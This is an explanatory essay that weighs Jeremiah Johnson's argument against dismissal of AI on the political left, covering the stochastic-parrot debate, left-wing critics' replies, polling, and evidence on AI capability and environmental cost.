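# Jeremiah Johnson's critique of AI dismissal on the political left

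## Who Jeremiah Johnson is and which views of AI he disputes

Jeremiah Johnson is an American political writer and podcaster who co-founded the Center for New Liberalism (CNL), a center-left advocacy group that supports the Democratic Party. In his newsletter, Infinite Scroll, he has argued that people left of center are wrong to dismiss artificial intelligence as useless hype, as a "stochastic parrot" or as an environmental scourge. The debate is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. "The left" here ranges from liberals to socialists, and Johnson is a liberal, so the dispute is largely within the left.

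Johnson has a master's degree in statistics and worked in consulting and data science before he turned to politics. In 2017 he and Colin Mortimer, then a student, took over r/neoliberal, a politics forum on Reddit. From 2018 they ran a volunteer group called the Neoliberal Project. In 2020 it joined the Progressive Policy Institute, an established Democratic think tank, and six months later it became the Center for New Liberalism. Because the group developed in stages, sources date it differently. The center's official biography, *Jeremiah Johnson*, gives 2017, while *The New Old Liberals* (2024), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives 2020.

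The group uses "new liberals" to mean open defenders of capitalism who also want a strong social safety net, a carbon tax, more immigration, freer trade and fewer limits on building homes. Logue's *The New Liberals’ Mission to Reorient the Democratic Party* describes a CNL sticker that lists nine core ideas, including "a tech-optimist society" and "pragmatism over populism". The socialist left was the group's rival from the start. The group's founders wanted to break socialist dominance of online politics, CJR reports, and its supporters put a globe emoji in their profiles in response to the socialists' red rose. Johnson's essay *Ugh, Capitalism* is subtitled "The laziest form of criticism on the internet". A socialist may well see his views on AI as a continuation of that older argument about markets and growth.

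Johnson hosts the New Liberal Podcast and is a contributing writer at The Dispatch, a center-right online magazine. Infinite Scroll covers "The Politics of Posting and the Social Internet", according to the tagline on Play Podcasts' *Infinite Scroll* page, and AI is one of its many topics. In May 2025 Johnson promoted a post called "Stop Calling Everything Slop", about the word for low-quality material that people produce in bulk, usually with AI. A month later he advertised an issue with the words "Deeper into our grim AI future", which suggests he is not simply an AI enthusiast. The podcast has since covered AI too. Play Podcasts' *The New Liberal Podcast* page lists episodes with the New York politician Alex Bores on "Abundance and AI" in April 2026 and the writer Andy Masley on data centers the following month.

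### The three claims

People who call AI a con argue that AI products do not do what their makers promise, and that salesmanship accounts for most of the money and excitement around them. The best-known statement of this view is *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. "The AI project has always been more fantasy than reality," they write, in a line quoted at the start of Publishers Weekly's review.

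Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book, review the fields where companies promise AI solutions, from therapy and legal advice to scientific discovery, and call these solutions "by and large, AI hype". They cite cases in which, by their account, someone oversold a system, people trusted it, and somebody was harmed. In 2020 an algorithm set the grades of British students who could not sit their exams, based partly on the results of earlier students at the same school, and officials withdrew the grades after protests. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, an LLM for science, and kept the public demo up for three days while scientists shared examples of its invented citations. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing precedents from ChatGPT that opposing counsel could not find.

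Bender and Hanna accept some machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which part of a scan needs a closer look, because these tools have a narrow job and have been thoroughly tested. Their position is therefore less sweeping than their book's title. Every failure with a date in the excerpt is from 2023 or earlier, which is a long time ago for this technology.

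The charge that AI is a con is separate from the claim that AI is a bubble, though people often conflate them. The bubble claim is that investors have put in far more than AI companies can earn. That can be true of a technology that works, as when railway investors lost fortunes on lines that carried passengers well.

The claim that AI is autocomplete, or a stochastic parrot, is about how the program works. An LLM starts from next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the unfinished sentence "She filled the kettle to make some", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, perhaps 60% for "tea", 25% for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". The software chooses one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation until there is a paragraph or a page. In symbols, the model estimates P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),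 the probability of the token in position t given all the tokens before it.

Developers train the model on text written by people. They compare its estimate with the word the author wrote, adjust the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable, and repeat this across a vast amount of text. Makers of current chatbots also train the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, rewarding its better attempts.

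The parrot comparison comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. They define a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by statistics about how those forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They base this definition on the argument that a program trained only on the form of language never gets access to what the language is about. They were writing about models such as GPT-3, about twenty months before ChatGPT appeared.

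In everyday use the idea has become shorter and blunter. Dan Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) quotes a speech that the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow published in December 2025, which calls AI "just a word guessing program". "Word guessing" is a fair description of the basic training task, but "just" is contentious. A model must have learned a fact to put a high probability on the right word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and the two sides disagree about whether enough of that kind of learning could ever amount to understanding.

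The claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" does not by itself mean that AI is useless. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that large models had improved results on various tasks, and they worried in part that people would believe the output because it is fluent.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also makes the environmental charge, arguing that for models of that size "the first consideration should be the environmental cost". It cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure, which included an automated search through many possible model designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Training BERT, an ordinary model of the period, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper's main concern is who would bear the environmental harm. Residents of the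 Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, yet the large models of the day served English speakers, and nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the Maldivian language.

Those numbers are for training models that are small by today's standards. The current complaint is mostly about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and the electricity they use and the water many of them need for cooling. Bender and colleagues anticipated this shift, noting that running a model for its users might cost far more in the long run than training it.

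### Dismissal and opposition

People can hate AI because they think it fails or because they fear how well it works. In *VET* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, separates these views by sorting public talk about AI by valence (whether it is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it will improve and spread). Morris finds four common narratives in the United States.

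| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Strongly positive | High | Fast |
| Doom | Strongly negative | High | Fast |
| Denial | Strongly negative | Low | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

The AI dismissal Johnson objects to is close to what Morris calls Denial, the view that current AI is fake, useless or about to collapse. Opposition to AI is broader than what Morris calls Doom, which centers on extinction and mass catastrophe. For example, a union may oppose AI because it expects the software to do its members' jobs well enough to replace them. That union is not in denial about AI, and it need not fear human extinction either.

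Proof that AI works would refute the case for dismissing it, but would leave much of the opposition to it unaffected. It would strengthen some of that opposition, because AI threatens more jobs if it does good work.

By this test, the charge that AI is a con is entirely dismissal. The claim that LLMs are parrots becomes dismissal only when someone argues from how an LLM works to what it will never be able to do. The environmental charge is ordinarily a form of opposition, because even a useful technology can pollute. It becomes dismissive when the speaker adds that the electricity produces nothing of use. Morris often finds this added claim in Denial narratives, which describe the money and energy going into AI as wasted on a technology that fails.

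Morris also sees a conflict within Denial, whose holders say that AI does not work but warn that it will do harm as it spreads. These claims seem compatible. The British grading algorithm, for example, did harm because it worked poorly and students could not avoid it. But a critic who fears the spread of a poor tool cannot coherently also predict that it will put everyone out of work by outperforming them.

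These views are not exclusive to the left. Morris names Bender and Hanna as examples of Denial, but also the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose objection is technical. Marcus thinks the present method of building AI will fail and that a method using explicit rules of logic would do better.

### How common dismissal is on the left

Kagan-Kans makes the strongest case that dismissal is the left's normal position. In a February 2026 essay for the online AI publication Transformer, Kagan-Kans argues that the left has talked itself into hating, mocking and ignoring AI all at once, and quotes four left-wing American magazines. *The Nation* says AI knows things only "in the same way that a calculator knows" a sum. *The New Republic* says chatbots "cannot 'think' or 'understand' language". *The New York Review of Books* says they "regurgitate and rearrange fragments", as plagiarists do, and *N+1* says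 LLMs have no judgment or intelligence, only "unrivaled pattern-processing power". Kagan-Kans also cites a social media post with more than 70,000 likes saying that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" and "makes things up", and traces all these remarks to the parrot paper, which has been cited about 8,000 times.

The quotations show that the autocomplete view is well established in these magazines, but they are weaker evidence of dismissal. All four are about whether a chatbot thinks, and none calls it useless. A tool can be useful without thinking, as a calculator is, and calling any of a chatbot's powers "unrivaled" is a compliment. The quotations were also chosen by one critic to make a point, in an essay that opens with an OpenAI employee's complaint that the left has "completely abdicated" its part in the debate. We therefore cannot infer from them how many writers on the left would disagree.

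Brooks and Dupuis (2025) analyzed a larger sample in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum. Niki Dupuis used Bluesky and Truth Social as stand-ins for the political left and right. Bluesky, where Johnson also posts, drew many left-leaning users away from Twitter, and Truth Social is Donald Trump's platform. The study began with about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts that contained AI-related keywords. After filtering, OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted some 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts from each network and graded each claim's attitude to AI.

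According to the study's text, 64% of the Bluesky claims were "very negative", against 15% on Truth Social. A commenter read the accompanying chart as showing that both figures belong to Bluesky, with 64% of its claims somewhat negative and 15% very negative, and that Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. A reply promised to alert Dupuis, but the discussion doesn't resolve the discrepancy, so the comparison between the platforms is unreliable. On either reading, at least 64% of the Bluesky claims were negative. Dupuis also searched the posts by hand and struggled to find any that clearly treated AI as a force for good. Someone defending the study in the comments conceded that it was "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but expected a better one to find the same lack of enthusiasm.

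So a writer from a "tech-optimist" group can expect a cool reception on Bluesky when the subject is AI, though not necessarily from people who think AI is fake. The grades record attitude (Morris's valence) and therefore put a user who finds chatbots worthless in the same category as one who expects to lose a job to them. Brooks and Dupuis measured hostility, and their numbers can't be used to estimate the rate of dismissal.

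Not everyone on the left dismisses AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, perhaps the best-known socialist in the United States, warns that AI is dangerous, and Kagan-Kans presents him as a lonely figure on the left for doing so. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, writes as a progressive, largely accepts Kagan-Kans's criticism and wants her side to "get our story straight" on what she considers the most consequential economic and social issue in a generation. An older socialist tradition looks forward to automation. Alex Williams, a political scientist at the University of East Anglia who has written in its favor, says in AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* that it would mean putting AI "under the control and direction of the people", presumably through the state. Johnson would disagree with Sanders and Williams about much to do with markets and ownership, but neither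 of them treats AI as a fake.

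## What Johnson argues and how readers responded

Johnson advertises his newsletter posts on Bluesky with a title and a line or two. These announcements show his subjects and sometimes his attitude, but not his arguments about whether AI is useless, a parrot or harmful to the environment, and they include no readers' replies on those points. Judging by his descriptions on Play Podcasts, none of the ten episodes of the Infinite Scroll podcast from September 2024 to February 2026 is about AI. Johnson may not share Kagan-Kans's arguments.

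Johnson (2025) subtitled "Stop Calling Everything Slop" "The degradation of a once-useful term", so he objects to people stretching the word but accepts that it once described something real. He also kept using it himself, listing "YouTube's slop problems" among the topics of his weekly roundup five weeks later and YouTube slop again in July.

How broadly people use the word "slop" matters for the argument about dismissal. In its narrow sense, the word means work of poor quality, so a critic has to look at a video before calling it slop. If it means anything made with AI, the critic has judged the work before seeing it and will never find a good use of the technology. Johnson may or may not make this argument himself. His title doesn't mention AI, and "everything" could include many things made without it.

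The June 2025 issue with "our grim AI future" in its subtitle was mainly about *Abundance*, a book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who want liberals to make it easier to build and invent things. Johnson said nobody in left-of-center politics could "shut up about" the book. He had interviewed Thompson that March and called the conversation one of his favorite episodes in a while. He jokes in many of his blurbs, so he may have been half joking when he called the AI future grim.

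Two weeks later he promised readers "serious developments in AI copyright law". Someone can care about AI copyright and still reject AI dismissal, since a novelist can object to a company training a model on her books no matter how well the model writes.

Johnson also treats social media as technology that works when he criticizes it. In August 2025 he wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had once talked of building human connections, but that Meta now designs its apps to maximize the time people spend alone scrolling through videos. The following month, after reading *The Sirens' Call* by the television host Chris Hayes, he wondered "how much of our lives we unconsciously surrender to algorithms". Yet in October he advised parents to give children a tablet as early as age three or four.

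Johnson comes closest to discussing AI regulation in a February 2026 interview with Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, about a child-safety bill called the Parents Over Platforms Act. In his introduction on Play Podcasts, Johnson says he has been skeptical of many past efforts to regulate child safety online, which he thinks could go very badly, but is "increasingly skeptical of the idea that we should simply do nothing". He considers Auchincloss's bill more nuanced than others and less likely to backfire. The introduction doesn't mention AI, and his view of child safety is compatible with either strict or light rules for AI companies.

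## How critics on the left answer

Critics of AI on the left have replied at length to the charge that they dismiss it, but to writers other than Johnson. Some were answering Kagan-Kans, and others had in mind the technology columnist Casey Newton, who complained in December 2024 about an "AI is fake and sucks" crowd. A few months later, the journalist Max Read, a self-described AI skeptic, asked who belonged to this crowd. Newton had named Gary Marcus but then conceded that Marcus didn't quite hold the view. The polling analyst Nate Silver, who accused left-wing intellectuals of "smug dismissiveness", seemed to Read to be reacting to two tweets. Read thought the complaints were mostly a response to a mood on social media, though he had seen that mood himself on Bluesky and often found it annoying.

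### Exploitation and ownership

Gita Jackson, a "hard leftist and gadget lover" who co-owns Aftermath, replied to Kagan-Kans within days in the site's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson argues that the left can't be against technology in general, since the leftists Jackson knows are all excited about high-speed rail or mRNA vaccines, and asks who benefits from AI. Silicon Valley once promised that machines would do the drudgery and people would work less, but Jackson says people had to work more when companies such as Uber and Lyft took over an industry. Jackson, who has spent a decade as a writer in a shrinking industry, thinks AI has so far improved life only for those who stand to get rich from it. The essay praises the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Jackson thinks they saw how owners could use technology against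 skilled workers, and didn't hate technology itself.

Bender's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people use the term, gives some good examples for this argument. After ChatGPT appeared, translators had less of their usual work. Clients offered some of them the job of correcting machine translations instead, which pays less but isn't correspondingly easier. Meanwhile the startup Mercor, which finds doctors, lawyers and physicists to do gig work for AI labs, reached a valuation of $10 billion. The translators' complaint doesn't depend on the software being useless, since clients wouldn't pay people to correct its output if it were.

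This is opposition to AI, not dismissal of it. Even if Johnson is entirely right that AI is more than hype, Jackson's question about who benefits still needs an answer. A liberal who favors markets and a strong safety net would probably answer it differently from a socialist, but they would be arguing about wages and ownership rather than whether AI is hype.

However, Jackson also defends dismissal. Kagan-Kans had argued that next-token prediction stops being simple once a computer has done it trillions of times in training. Jackson replies that it's "exactly as simple as it sounds", and that LLMs are therefore pattern-matching machines that can't reason. That conclusion doesn't follow. A weather forecast also comes from simple arithmetic repeated billions of times, and it is still a good guide to whether it will rain. Jackson's other evidence is that chatbots often miscount the Rs in "strawberry".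 That was an embarrassing mistake, but a model receives text as tokens, not letters, so spelling is a poor test of its reasoning.

The writer Margaret Killjoy combines the two positions more successfully. In *AI Doesn't Work and We All Know it Doesn't Work*, Killjoy argues that the people in charge will happily replace workers with robots that fail all the time, because they would rather accept shoddy work than pay for good work. Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, similarly suggests that AI could transform society even if it performs poorly. The argument is most convincing where customers have no alternative, as with a government benefits office or an insurer's phone line, and weaker where they can go to a competitor who does the work properly. Killjoy's title contradicts Johnson on whether AI is useful, but the claim about employers would still hold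 if Johnson were right.

### Whether "does it work?" is the right question

In 2024, Molly White made the most careful version of a different case in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* White, best known as a critic of cryptocurrency, tested the tools on her own work. She asked Anthropic's Claude to proofread a newsletter, and it flagged eight problems, five of them real errors (including one inside a quotation). ChatGPT wrote her a short program to convert a file's format, which worked once she filled in the file's location. On a larger coding project, GitHub's Copilot kept suggesting plausible code that didn't run, and she turned it off. She compared the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

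White argues that AI's benefits are too small to justify its harms. She cites the electricity and water it uses, the badly paid contractors who label data and sometimes look at traumatic material, and the writers who lose work to a program that does it worse. She also doubts that many of the tasks AI does well are worth doing. For example, if one person uses AI to write an email and another uses it to read the email, the email may have been unnecessary. But she warns fellow critics against dismissing AI outright, because readers who have found it useful will stop trusting them.

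Because White weighs AI's benefits against its drawbacks, a change in either can change her conclusion. She tested the chatbots of early 2024, which were much weaker than today's, so her assessment of the benefits is out of date. The drawbacks have changed too, and a reader would have to weigh them against the benefits again.

Joshi (2026), in *Does Generative AI “Work”?*, argues that critics can accept that AI works and still oppose it. Ketan Joshi has spent fifteen years writing about the harm fossil fuels do, and his New Republic essay replies to Newton's division of AI's critics into those who think it's fake and those who take it seriously. Joshi points out that fossil fuels work too, and that a climate campaigner can admit that a coal plant supplies electricity and still want to close it. According to the essay's subtitle, generative AI works in the same way, "narrowly, intermittently,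 and with a lot of nasty side effects".

The comparison with fossil fuels is a good answer to anyone who thinks proof of usefulness should end the argument. But it also creates a problem for Joshi, because fossil fuels' usefulness makes them hard to give up, and campaigners made progress when solar and wind power offered a replacement. If AI is like coal, its opponents need to offer a substitute or persuade people to go without it.

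"Narrowly" and "intermittently" are also claims about how well AI works, so Joshi is still addressing that question. His essay includes a test of chart reading in which errors compounded, which is a serious problem for research. If a model reads each number correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a calculation that needs twenty numbers will have all its inputs correct only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Joshi concludes that the issue is honesty, and that nobody can be truthful while relying on a system designed to "fabricate the aesthetics of accuracy". This objection would apply much less to a model that got nearly all the numbers right and showed where it found them.

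The environmental part of the argument doesn't depend on how capable AI is. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) points to utilities and developers that are building gas plants based on forecasts of AI demand. If the demand never comes, the plants will still exist, and for the climate "every new gas plant built is one too many". This directly challenges Johnson's view that the left is wrong to call AI an environmental scourge, but it doesn't contradict the claim that AI is useful.

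Some critics think the question is flawed because "AI" isn't one thing. Bender notes that the label covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and chat, and argues that salespeople use the appeal of the chatbots to sell the others. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that people who protest against AI as a single agent inadvertently reinforce the hype and power of the companies selling it. If they're right, "AI is useless" is as confused a slogan as "AI will change everything", and critics should name the product they object to.

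### Form and meaning

Bender's best-known argument does defend one of the views Johnson rejects, that LLMs are stochastic parrots. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set it out for fellow researchers, some of whom were writing that models such as BERT "understand" language. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between forms and what people intend to communicate. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where M is a set of pairs (e, i), e is an expression and i is an intent that somebody can use it to evoke. To understand e is to work out i. The argument then runs as follows:

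1. Communicative intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
2. A language model trains only on predicting strings of text, so it encounters only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn which intents go with which expressions.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They illustrate the third step with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help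 making a weapon, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on it.

Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about the bear, but Bender hasn't changed her mind. She wrote in her 2026 article that they are still "only manipulating linguistic form". She argues that they seem to understand because readers make sense of a sentence by imagining a mind behind it and working out what it meant to convey. We can't help doing this even when a machine produced the words. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by a fixed rule, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

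The main objection is to the idea that meaning has to come from outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without having anything to point to. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like, since a country could make them of glass or replace them with barcodes. A stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its connections to other concepts. Text contains a lot of information about those connections because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the connections from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

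They also cite evidence that models learn such structure. A model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of color, meaning which colors are close to each other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar match between the numbers language models use to represent words and those vision models use to represent images. The match is close enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. So an octopus with some help connecting his words to pictures might be able to identify a coconut. He would still need the pictures, and Piantadosi and Hill accept that a text-only model is missing part of what people mean.

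It's hard to see what evidence would settle this. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They admitted that if these programs became as good as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic can say the same about any task a model masters. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the answer depend on one's theory of meaning. If meaning is only reference, the link between a word and a thing, text-only models don't have it. They may have what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, which differs between "the morning star" and "the evening star" even though both refer to Venus.

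The scope of Bender and Koller's argument matters more to the dispute about dismissal than whether it is true. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) notes that the argument predicts nothing about how models will perform on tasks that take place entirely in language, which include a good deal of office work. The argument also supports no strong prediction about models trained in other ways. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and conceded that photos, or code with tests showing what it should output, might teach a program some meaning. The makers of current chatbots train them with images, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Bender's 2026 article mentions the ratings only as an example of hidden human labor, not as a possible source of meaning.

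Johnson could be right that AI is useful even if language models are only "stochastic parrots". Bender and Koller described what models learn from linguistic form as a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications".

### Is the left winning?

Brian Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine* is a history of the Luddites, answered Kagan-Kans on politics. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he argues that the left can't have abdicated if the public agrees with it. Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions have often stopped data centers, and laws to restrain AI have found majority support in New York, Colorado and California. The public also cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs. Merchant gives much of the credit to left-liberal critics and some to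 AI executives, because they keep announcing that they will automate everyone's work.

*Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (Gyauch-Lewis and Moran, 2025) had already used polls to try to persuade the party that opposing the industry would be popular. In a Pew survey from April 2025, 17% of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. An Axios poll found 72% of respondents pessimistic, while an NBC poll found voters evenly divided. In a Quinnipiac poll, people in households earning over $200,000 expected AI to do them more good than harm by three to one, while those in households earning under $50,000 expected the reverse by two to one.

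These polls are more than a year old, and they show that AI is unpopular but not that people think it's fake. In the YouGov poll that Gyauch-Lewis and Moran cite, the most common feeling was caution (54%), which people don't usually feel about something they believe does nothing. Concern came second at 47%, and skepticism, the feeling closest to dismissal, came third at 44%.

Public hostility didn't immediately become Democratic policy either. In April 2025 The New Republic's *Democrats Are Embracing AI for the Dumbest Possible Reason* complained that nearly everyone in the party except Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would support huge data center projects once somebody mentioned competition with China. As the 2026 midterms approached, electricity bills made the issue harder to avoid. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, the climate activist Bill McKibben quoted a prediction that many people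 would be "single-issue, split-ticket voters" because of it. The Democrats won in November, and Reuters reported that investors were worried the result might slow data center construction. That isn't evidence that AI decided the election, and someone who votes against a data center because of her power bill may have no opinion about whether chatbots understand language.

Bracy's view is useful because she is on Merchant's side. Her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than forty left-leaning groups that has made progress on AI rules in California, and it works on the assumption that AI will have profound effects. She agrees that the left is doing better than Kagan-Kans thinks, but attributes much of this to the industry's "almost comically villainous" way of talking about its plans. She thinks the right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, tells a better story about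 what AI does to families and the dignity of work. She argues that the left can't compete if it has already conceded that the technology isn't important. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* expresses a similar worry from the socialist left, that it is giving up a chance to shape AI.

This criticism doesn't apply to Merchant himself. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and that nobody seriously disputes that it can write code. His argument defends opposition to AI, but it doesn't answer Johnson's objection to dismissal, because a popular view can still be wrong.

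The worry that people who think AI is fake won't regulate it is only partly justified. Governments regulate quack medicines because the medicines don't work, and Bender wants rigorous testing of AI systems before anyone uses them. But someone who expects AI to fail has little reason to plan for its success, for example by preparing support for workers who lose their jobs because AI does them well. White's experience gives some support to the related worry that dismissive people won't learn to use AI. She privately wrote LLMs off as more or less useless after a few poor results, and changed her mind only after learning how to prompt them.

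## What the evidence says about ability, usefulness and environmental cost

*AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge together proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nobody had previously proved this 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, so a language model that could only rearrange text people had already written should have failed. The proof is written in Lean, a computer language whose checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It first ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

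Claude can't have copied this proof, because nobody had written one. The shared credit doesn't show whether Alpöge supplied the ideas, but rewriting a proof at less than half a percent of its length is also work with no original to copy. Every proof by a human mathematician recombines known symbols and methods, so a defender of the parrot label would need more than that to dismiss this one. If "recombination" includes proving new theorems, it gives no reason to expect LLMs to fail at anything in particular.

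The proof is much weaker evidence about whether Claude understands mathematics. Bender argues that a program trained on linguistic form can't learn meaning from it, and a Lean proof's correctness depends only on its form. The checker confirms the proof by applying rules to symbols, and nobody thinks the checker understands prime numbers. Someone can therefore accept the proof and still agree with Bender about meaning.

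### What "word guessing" leaves out

The journalist Kelsey Piper criticizes the word-guessing description in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Piper is responding to Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that LLMs produce text "by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely literally false but give educated readers the wrong idea.

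Piper installed a version of GPT-2 that had gone through only the first stage of training, next-token prediction, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence as a history book might, with an invented president who resigned under fire. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced text about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. Claude answered the same request in mediocre verse that named Rutherford B. Hayes.

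The difference comes partly from later training, in which developers reward the model's better answers. The model still assigns a probability to every token, but that probability now depends on which tokens have tended to lead to high-scoring answers and no longer estimates what a person would have written next.

A commenter objected that all LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The commenter is right about how the program produces text, so Piper goes too far in calling Harper's description false. The GPT-2 test also exaggerates the contrast, because some of the gap between GPT-2 and Claude is due to size, as Piper partly concedes. But "guessing" suggests that the next word already exists, which isn't the case when a chatbot answers a new question.

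Piper's other argument is about what the programs can do. While Piper wrote the essay, Claude was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Piper told Claude there was a screenshot of the error on the desktop. Claude found the image, read the message and fixed the fault. A commenter said the same company's model added a feature to a project but also introduced several bugs, and saved no time overall. Both stories are anecdotes, and tests on many tasks give broader evidence.

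### Long tasks and real work

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on tasks that take the expert an hour, however long the model itself needs. In the simplest version, the probability of success on a task of length t is

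p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That growth is evidence against predictions that AI would stay roughly where it was in 2024.

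Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It mostly does, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this account, the earlier growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked, and the more recent growth was harder to achieve.

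The second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), examines errors in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

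Benchmark tasks also differ from jobs. METR added some tasks that depend on judgment, including one that asked models to design an AI evaluation METR could use in its own research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though the best model reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI ability.

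OpenAI found similarly mixed results internally. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves, complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. OpenAI calls this unevenness "the jagged frontier" in the subtitle of its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026).

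In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmarks mislead. At an 80% success rate, agents complete tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Some of that gap may reflect which jobs employees choose to hand over, but the gap still gives good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do years of research unsupervised. It is weaker support for the view that AI can't do the work at all, since Naam describes the same data as impressive.

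### Usefulness

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. This is some evidence that AI is useful, since most people would try a useless product and stop. But these are the companies' own counts, and Google can raise Gemini's by putting the app in front of people who already use its other products, so a user may be someone who pressed a button once. Frequent use by people who could work without AI is better evidence of usefulness.

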